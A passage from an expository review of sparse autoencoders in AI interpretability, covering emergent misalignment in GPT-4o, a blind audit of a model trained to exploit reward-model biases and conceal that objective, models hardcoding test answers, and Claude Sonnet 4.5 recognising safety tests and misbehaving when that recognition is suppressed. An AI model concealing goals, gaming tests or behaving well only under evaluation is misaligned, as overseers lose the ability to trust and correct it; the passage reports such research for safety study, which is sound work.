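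Grouping the latents by type of risk can also make them seem more alarming. The deception and social manipulation category includes a latent for text that expresses an opinion, and the power-seeking category includes one for mentions of harm and abuse. Several latents have nearly identical descriptions, such as two for modifying viruses to make them more dangerous. They may differ in ways that the short descriptions leave out, as the three base64 latents did.

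The researchers tested the names of four latents more carefully by having a larger Claude model rate, for each latent, how well about 1,000 passages matched its name. Passages that activated a latent strongly nearly always matched, while those that activated it weakly often did not. But the researchers chose these four (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport) because their meanings were straightforward, and none was about safety. They also found it hard to measure how often a latent fails to fire when its concept is present.

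Both errors would matter if a latent were used as an alarm. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that shutting down a model whenever its code-error latent fired would cause too many false alarms, while a higher threshold would miss real errors. Templeton and colleagues say only that their latents are plausibly useful for safety, and do not claim to have built such an alarm.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a later study of the same model, found that a latent's name may not predict the effect of steering it, even when the name is reasonable. The study tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics on multiple-choice questions. Sonnet's general abilities stayed largely intact between −5 and 5 on the study's steering scale. Within that range, raising a latent named "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% on a standard test. It also increased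 age bias by 13%, although the latent does not necessarily fire on text about age.

Political latents had similar side effects. Over the same range, a latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while a latent about immigration itself raised it by 4. The abortion latent also had its expected effect, raising the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and a latent for neutrality reduced all nine kinds of social bias tested. Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a latent does not reliably indicate how the latent will affect the output.

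### Whether the safety latents recur

If the safety-relevant latents match real features of Sonnet, a larger dictionary should usually contain them too, perhaps in narrower versions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* checked this by comparing entries in the appendix. Of the 22 latents listed from the 1-million dictionary, 7 had a related entry from the 34-million dictionary. The other 15, including latents for political revolution, spying on people and phishing attacks, had none. The post takes this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, so whether a dictionary contains an important one may depend on chance.

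The count is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares two published lists rather than the full dictionaries. The lists are clearly incomplete. For example, all 11 latents listed under the dangers of AI come from the largest dictionary, but a latent for AI escaping human control appeared in the smallest one when Sonnet was asked about its feelings. A latent with no match in the appendix could easily have one among the millions of unlisted latents.

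Matching by description also takes judgement, so a stricter or more generous reader could get a noticeably different total. The post pairs a latent for people planning terrorist attacks with one for bombs and terrorist tactics, which is a loose match. It lists no counterpart for a latent about betrayal and friends turning on each other, although the "treacherous turns" latent seems about as close.

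Comparing the latents' directions would be a better test. Templeton and colleagues did this for a few neighbourhoods of related latents, but not for the safety list as a whole. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A group of earthquake latents appeared only in the two larger dictionaries. A broad safety latent could have split as the San Francisco one did, so that no single latent in a larger dictionary had a similar description.

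Results from other models suggest that the true recurrence rate could be well above 7 in 22, but they also suggest that the post's worry is reasonable. Peng and colleagues found that most directions in their mid-sized dictionaries reappeared in every larger one. In Paulo and Belrose's test on Llama 3 8B, however, changing only the random seed left most latents without a match. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders could not run either test on its safety-relevant latents.

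## Latents that explained misbehaviour in GPT-4o and in a blind audit

Two studies in 2025 began with a model that misbehaved, rather than with a concept such as deception, as most searches for safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had. Researchers at OpenAI knew what GPT-4o did wrong after certain kinds of training, but not why. At Anthropic, several teams received a model with a hidden objective and had to identify that objective. Later that year, Anthropic compared the latents of a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at two points in its training to see which had changed most.

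### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that insecure code is only one of many triggers of emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. A grading model marked an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or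 unethical acts.

Training the model on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it misaligned in general, but training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, o3-mini, when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers instead of giving it wrong answers to copy. Because a reward is a single number and carries little information, the researchers took this as a sign that training was strengthening something the model already contained.

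### Ranking latents by how much training changed them

To find out what that was, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents for the middle layer of GPT-4o. They had trained it on the base model, the version that has only learned to continue text, so none of the bad advice had influenced its dictionary. For each latent they computed

change = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

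over the tokens of the test conversations. They averaged the changes across nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.

Comparing a model's latents before and after training is a form of model diffing. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, had earlier fine-tuned the dictionary along with the model. Wang and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed, which is simpler but would miss anything the original SAE had no latent for.

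An increase in a latent's activity could be a harmless side effect, so the researchers used steering to test whether the latents caused misalignment. They added each of the 1,000 directions in turn to the activation vectors of the original GPT-4o. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then studied the ten most effective latents in detail. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

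| Latent | Rank by increase on the test questions | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
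| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The toxic-persona latent had the strongest effect, although nine others had increased more. Someone who read only the top of the ranking by increase would not have known which latent mattered most, and would have missed most of the other nine latents that had strong effects.

The middle column depends on test questions already known to bring out the misbehaviour. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have such questions, so the researchers repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The four latents at the top of the table still ranked in the first 100. An auditor who examined all 100 could therefore have come across those four with only the training data and the two versions of the model. But the steering test needs a measure of misbehaviour, and without one the auditor could not have told which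 of the 100 latents caused it.

### What the toxic-persona latent responds to

In ordinary web text, the latent activates most strongly on passages that quote morally dubious characters. One of the strongest examples is a conversation in which wartime airmen joke about firing on mansions. The latent's name fits some other examples less well, such as a tongue-in-cheek history of Texas. Within a passage, the latent often peaks on unremarkable words, so it seems to track the general character of a long stretch of text rather than particular words.

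In chat logs, the latent fires on offensive material and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. It responds most to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. To test this, the researchers scored prompts by the latent's highest activity. A randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind outscored a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time, and it outscored a jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

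When they steered GPT-4o with the latent, it answered like a cartoon villain. Offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

The evidence for "toxic" is strong, because what activates the latent matches what it causes. Calling it a "persona" further claims that it represents a character and not just a tone or a topic. The gap between the two kinds of jailbreak supports this claim, but the grading model sorted the jailbreaks by whether they described a *transgressive* character in detail, and such prompts may just contain more toxic text. Prompts that describe a pleasant character in equal detail would help separate the two explanations.

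One experiment partly explains why training on bad car advice would strengthen such a latent. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Prediction improved on every dataset of wrong answers and got worse on nearly all the datasets of correct ones. Strengthening this one direction would therefore be an easy way to lower the loss when fine-tuning on wrong answers. The same direction also affects how the model talks about crime and power, so fine-tuning on a narrow topic would change the model's behaviour more broadly.

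The toxic-persona latent affected only some kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong answers had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd replies, while training on subtly wrong answers tended to activate the latent for understatement.

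### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

In every subject Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the toxic-persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent's activity on one test question was enough to classify a model accurately.

This result partly reflects how the researchers chose the latents. They had ranked them by how much they increased in nine of the misaligned models, and with 2.1 million to choose from, it would be surprising if none separated a small set of models. Results on models not used in the ranking are more informative.

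In one such test, they mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in varying proportions. The model became misaligned with 25% wrong answers, but the latent was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. For code, the latent also rose at 5%, and misalignment appeared at 75%. The researchers suggest using latents as an early warning, which is reasonable for detecting bad training data. However, a warning at 5% that the model was already misbehaving would have been false by the only measure they had.

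The latent, chosen for one kind of misbehaviour, also gave some warning of another. Its activation rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 questions but did worse than a comparison model on tests of deception and of sabotaging oversight.

The latent doesn't respond to everything that looks like misalignment. GPT-4o also gave some harmful answers after brief training on human-written data, including harmless data, but the latent was not very active in those models. Many of these answers were nearly incoherent, and the researchers think they have a different cause. If so, the latent is specific to one mechanism, which supports the explanation but makes the latent less useful as a general detector.

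### How little training reversed the effect

The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Those steps used 140 examples in total, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%.

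In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on correct code, and the activation of its toxic-persona latent fell but did not return to its original level. Unrelated good examples may suppress the general bad behaviour while the model keeps some of what it learned from the bad examples.

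### What researchers already suspected

An explanation in terms of characters was already in circulation before OpenAI's study.

In 2024, Joshi and colleagues proposed that language models learn a mixture of personas from their training text, some truthful and some not, and infer from the context which one to continue. They also found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones, roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment. In 2023, Shah and colleagues showed that asking a model to adopt a persona could bypass its safety training.

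After training that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, along with names such as AntiGPT. Anyone reading those transcripts could have formed the persona hypothesis without looking inside the model.

Finding a direction that controls the effect doesn't require an SAE. In a study from about the same time, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Steering an aligned model with the difference made it misaligned, and removing that direction from several misaligned models made them less misaligned. The method needs answers already sorted into aligned and misaligned, which the researchers had.

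The SAE helped connect the direction to ordinary text. A difference between two averages can control a model, but it doesn't come with examples of where else in the training text the same direction is active. The SAE gave Wang and colleagues those examples, which included dubious characters and sarcasm. They write that they made progress more quickly with the SAE than with simpler methods, which is informative as a report of their experience but is not a measured comparison.

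The toxic persona was thus a specific version of an existing idea. The sarcasm latents were arguably more unexpected. Several of the most effective latents concern people who say the opposite of what they mean, and neither the insecure code nor the theory about truthful personas gave particular reason to expect them.

Later searches have started with some idea of what to look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the ranking by cancelling out changes that come only from training on a particular subject. It then takes the 200 latents with the largest increase and the 200 with the largest decrease in each subject and selects from them by hand, giving priority to those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or a mocking tone. This is efficient if the 2025 explanation is right, but it would probably miss a different cause.

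### A model with a hidden objective

Unlike OpenAI's researchers, the investigators in the blind audit did not have the advantage of knowing what the model did wrong. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the audit in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. A reward model can have biases, and a chatbot trained on its scores may learn to exploit them even when this makes its answers worse for the user. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to do this deliberately, using 52 biases they had made up. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* mentions two of them, a preference for recipes that include chocolate and one for a style of variable name that Python programmers normally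 avoid.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the training worked:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents that described the biases as facts about reward models.
2. Further training taught it to exploit most of the biases in its answers. The researchers held back five, so that they could test whether the model had learned the general objective or only a list of habits.
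3. A last stage taught it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

One of the invented biases gave the model a reason for secrecy. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might have affected a model's behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had samples of its training data and its weights, which let them examine its activations. All three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and did not find it.

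### How an SAE helped the auditors

Wang and colleagues report that some of the teams identified the problem using an SAE and traced it to the training data. VentureBeat reports that latents connected with the objective were active even when the model answered innocuous questions. One useful place to look was the token that opens the assistant's turn, where the model has read the question but not yet written anything.

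A latent that fires on a harmless question gives auditors a clue that ordinary conversation doesn't. The organisers had a definite answer to check the auditors' conclusions against.

However, the SAE had an unusual advantage, because its training text included the synthetic documents, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues note. It had therefore processed many descriptions of the biases and could form latents for them. An SAE trained only on ordinary text would be unlikely to contain a latent for an invented bias. The setup isn't unrealistic, since a company auditing its own model could train an SAE on all of that model's data, but many real problems will not come with documents that describe them.

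### Whether behaviour or training data would have been enough

Talking to the model was not enough for the fourth team in the time it had. Its failure does not show that the SAE was necessary, because the team also lacked the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on having samples of that data. To separate the effects of the SAE and the data, the organisers would have needed one team with an SAE but no data, and another with data but no access to the model's activations.

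Unusual ways of sampling the model could also reveal the secret. The last stage of training had taught the model not to reveal it when writing as the assistant, so researchers had it write the *user's* next message. In the original study, this produced information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a text about the assistant. Even the lower rate gives about a 70% chance of at least one revealing sample in 100, although an investigator would still have to recognise it.

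A replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues reversed this result. They built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more thoroughly to resist questioning. Both sampling tricks failed almost completely on this model. The researchers then used a public SAE that had never processed the synthetic documents. They added up each latent's activity on the assistant token over many prompts and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

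One of those latents fired wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film for no reason, used a needless decimal point or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents. This suggests that the model had linked these seemingly unrelated habits, which would be hard to see from its answers alone.

But the researchers already knew the 52 biases when they interpreted the latent. In the original Llama, the latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and on discussions of machine learning. An auditor who looked it up would have found a description with no reference to rewards. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they do not know whether the latent would have helped a team that was still searching.

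Anthropic has since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered a hidden goal using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one run, it guessed from the latents that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

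In a larger experiment, however, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model tested. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an agent different tools, with 16 attempts at each model. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue.

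SAE latents did help in one case. The target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws, and the agent discovered this through conversation in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 attempts. Two of the tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs each led to success in 15.

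In another case, the target inserted fixed answers into programs to pass tests. The SAE produced a latent about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not use this clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A latent narrows the search, but someone still has to think of the misbehaviour that would explain it.

AuditBench is not a fair test of the method that worked on GPT-4o, because its SAE tool listed the strongest latents on 50 general prompts instead of comparing the model before and after training. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

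### Recognition of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic applied the before-and-after comparison to a model it was about to release. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), it trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through its later training. It then used several sets of test prompts to measure which latents' activations had increased most between an early version and the final one. Some were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence or blackmailing somebody.

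The table shows where five latents ranked among the ten largest increases on four of these tests. A dash means the latent was not in the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
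| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic interprets the first four as showing that the model had come to recognise the scenarios as artificial. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

#### What happened when researchers suppressed the latents

On 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers steered against the four latents and ten other directions they thought might be related. All of these reduced the remarks, and some also made the model misbehave, in up to 8–9% of cases. Steering against ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so the result was not just damage from steering.

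The effect was a few percent in tests of research sabotage and zero in tests of financial crimes. Even the worst result on the honeypots was below the rate of about 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, so recognising tests explains only part of the improvement.

Anthropic also asked whether the latents matter when nobody interferes with them. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved often enough to study, and looked at answers that did not mention testing. The activity of the four latents was only slightly better than chance at predicting which of those answers were misaligned.

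#### What evaluators already knew

Tests had shown signs of the problem before the latents did. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model had refused or objected on the grounds that the scenario looked suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it investigated further because of both the rise in such remarks and the change in latents.

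The comparison did add evidence that the model's remarks could not provide. For the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompts, before the model wrote anything, so the increase in the "fake or suspicious content" latent could not have come from the model's own comments. In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files but did not mention a test. When the researchers steered against a direction for testing, it deleted them. They had derived that direction from a pair of contrasting sentences, not from the SAE, which suggests that they could pursue the idea with simpler tools once they had it.

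The researchers used judgement in deciding which changes to take seriously. The lists of largest increases also included latents for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. The researchers replaced the automatic descriptions of all five latents in the table with their own labels. They left the sexual roleplay latent out of their steering tests, although it had increased more than any other on the financial-crime scenarios. That increase may be another sign that the model treated those scenarios as make-believe, or it may have a cause that nobody has identified.

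#### Later use in audits

Anthropic has kept using the method, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents among the practical tools used in the model's alignment assessment. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, with modest effects on behaviour so far.

The number of latents to examine remains an obstacle. Anthropic researchers write that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of active latents, many of which concern grammar or word choice. They are experimenting with SAEs that average over a whole conversational turn instead of using single tokens. For Opus 4.6, they narrowed the search with contrasting prompts, which makes it manageable but requires someone to decide beforehand which contrast matters.

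## Whether sparse autoencoders are better at unknown concepts than at known ones

Latents gave investigators useful clues in the blind audit and in the study of GPT-4o, but in other tests simpler methods did as well or better. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues offer a way to predict when SAEs will help, arguing that they may be a poor choice when someone already knows which concept to look for or change, but are especially useful for finding out which concept matters.

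### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In detection and steering, a researcher names a concept, such as happiness, then looks for it in a text or tries to make the model express it. Asking what makes readers click on a headline instead requires finding a concept that nobody has yet specified.

Peng and colleagues give reasons to expect SAEs to perform worse than other methods when the concept is an input. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents cannot contain more information about a concept than the vector does, and they usually contain less. A linear probe, by contrast, can use the whole vector. In steering, the main alternative is to prompt the model for the concept, and developers train models to follow such requests.

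A probe is little help in finding unknown concepts, because someone has to propose a concept before training a probe for it. An SAE supplies a long but manageable list of candidates, which a researcher can rank by any criterion. One of the paper's examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who used close relatives of SAEs to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and further interventions supported this. A latent for animals in general would not have made clear whether the model had planned that particular word.

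The paper's argument has softened since 2025. Its original title, which Peng and colleagues still cite in their work on the atomic theory, recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". The 2026 version drops that phrase and acknowledges a growing number of good results with known concepts.

### Detection and steering

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested concept detection on 113 data sets. The task in each was to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard kinds that used the activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B directly.

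For each data set, the researchers used separate validation data to choose the best method, then checked whether including SAE classifiers among the options improved the test results. Including them made the results slightly worse on average. SAEs did not help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong. Overall, SAE classifiers beat the other methods on 2.2% of the data sets.

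SAE classifiers also often generalized worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one case, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. For steering, a language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

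| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the failure in detection came from the descriptions rather than the dictionary. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. Using labelled examples to choose the latent instead closed most of the gap. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering, although SAEs steered better than linear probes.

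According to Peng and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind responded to this research by giving SAEs a lower priority.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matched latents performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original descriptions, so some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts. The method also needs labelled text, whereas one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it can find concepts without labels.

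### From headlines to hypotheses

The most developed case of a concept as output is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed for social scientists. Several of them also wrote *Position*. The method takes a collection of texts with an outcome for each, such as the number of clicks, and proposes concepts that might predict the outcome:

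1. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, and an SAE learns a dictionary of roughly a thousand latents from these vectors. The SAE does not use the outcomes.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. It includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until the desired number of latents remains, usually 20.
3. GPT-4o compares texts on which a latent is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. It writes three descriptions, and the method keeps the one that best separates a further 200 texts.
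4. A smaller language model reads texts that played no part in the earlier steps and marks which ones fit each description. A second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

The last step tests the description and not the latent. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power can disappear between the two. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that do not, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

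|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − r) / q

Here r measures how well the description and the latent agree. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. The number q is the smaller of the share of texts that do not fit the description and the share of texts that do not activate the latent.

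Suppose q is 0.95. If r is 0.9, the description can lose at most about 0.11 of the latent's effect. If r is 0.84, it can lose 0.17, which is more than the whole effect of every significant headline hypothesis but one. The inequality shows why accurate descriptions matter, but in practice the evidence has to come from the test on new texts.

#### Forty-five hypotheses out of sixty

Movva and colleagues used three real data sets. The first contains pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy tested for the same article, and the task is to predict which one got more clicks. The second contains Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and the third contains speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 with each speaker's party. They held back 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches for the final test.

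HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics by clustering their embeddings. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per data set, and the table gives the number that were significant in a regression containing all 20.

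| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The hypotheses share a regression, so a method gains little by rewording the same idea. The significance threshold was also strict, at p < 0.0025, to correct for 20 tests.

HypotheSAEs had a smaller lead in predicting the outcome. For headlines, its 20 hypotheses together scored an AUC of 0.69, versus 0.66 for the next best method. For reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, though partly by using hypotheses that nearly restated the question, such as disappointment with the meal as a whole. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. So the SAE mainly contributed a wider range of distinct ideas.

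The comparison so far does not isolate the effect of the SAE, because the methods also write descriptions differently. The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* therefore tests replacing the SAE while keeping the rest of the procedure. The replacements were the raw embedding numbers, their principal components, and the units of a small network trained on the outcome. The best of these produced 30 significant hypotheses, 15 fewer than with the SAE. The SAE therefore seems to account for 15 of the 21 additional significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs produced compared with NLParam. Its latents were also easier to describe accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.84 against 0.64 for the best alternative.

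Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and interpretable. BERTopic came second with seven.

The researchers also tested the methods on Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. They gave each text a positive label if it belonged to one of several topics, then checked whether each method could recover those topics without being told what they were. HypotheSAEs was usually the best, but its lead over BERTopic, an older clustering method, was modest on these ordinary topics. Its average F1 score for matching the five Wikipedia topics was 0.58, against 0.48 for BERTopic, and for the bills it was 0.67 against 0.65.

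#### What the researchers call new

Movva and colleagues say their method uncovered new hypotheses in data that others already studied closely. One is that headlines evoking discomfort or embarrassment attract more clicks. An earlier study had found that negative words attract more clicks, and the new hypothesis narrows this to a particular kind of negativity. The difference in outcome between headlines with and without this kind of negativity was 0.16.

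To check whether such hypotheses improved prediction, the researchers compared them with five from an earlier study that had used a language model to produce new ideas for marketing. Those five alone predicted the better headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. For speeches, the researchers compared the hypotheses with 300 phrases that economists had linked to one party or the other. Of 33 significant hypotheses, 28 still helped to predict the speaker's party when the regression included those phrases.

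This is good evidence of an unexpected finding because the earlier studies show what others had already proposed. But those studies cover only five hypotheses, and experienced headline writers may have known about embarrassment for years. A hypothesis can add predictive power without being new to people who work in the field.

The results also do not show what causes clicks, because two headlines for the same article can differ in many ways, even though Upworthy showed them to readers at random. A pattern may also hold only in some groups of texts, or reverse between groups. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so researchers can account for such groups. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) calls for combining large-scale hypothesis generation with formal statistical testing.

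### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A biological case from January 2026 began with a clearer expectation. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes Pleiades, a family of models trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. The training data include methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The company Prima Mente used the largest Pleiades model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in the blood. The interpretability company Goodfire then investigated how the model detected the disease.

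Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the researchers expected methylation to be the main signal because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. They first trained probes, which showed that the model's last layer contained information about both methylation and fragment length but could not show which of these the diagnosis relied on. The researchers therefore trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

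The nine latents probably represent fewer than nine separate discoveries. When the researchers plotted the embeddings, fragment length followed a smooth U-shaped curve, so the SAE may have divided one continuous quantity among several latents, as SAEs do with character counts and circles.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, they selected 11 that consistently distinguished patients from healthy people in a group of 81, and fitted a simple classifier. They tried it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA.

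| Measurements used | AUC on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This evidence is independent, since both the people and the method of diagnosis differed from those in the first group, but it is limited. The interval for fragment length only just excludes chance performance. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so 25 people are too few to establish that length is the better signal. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way.

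The same classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, no better than chance. Goodfire sees this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, though a classifier that transfers poorly to new data would give the same result. The company acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the data collection method rather than the disease.

Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, and this investigation had included it among its probes. Its importance to the diagnosis was unexpected, though, and here the SAE did help change what the researchers studied next. They did not report whether a simpler test, such as measuring how much the diagnosis depended on the direction found by the length probe, would have led to the same conclusion.

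### How well the distinction holds up

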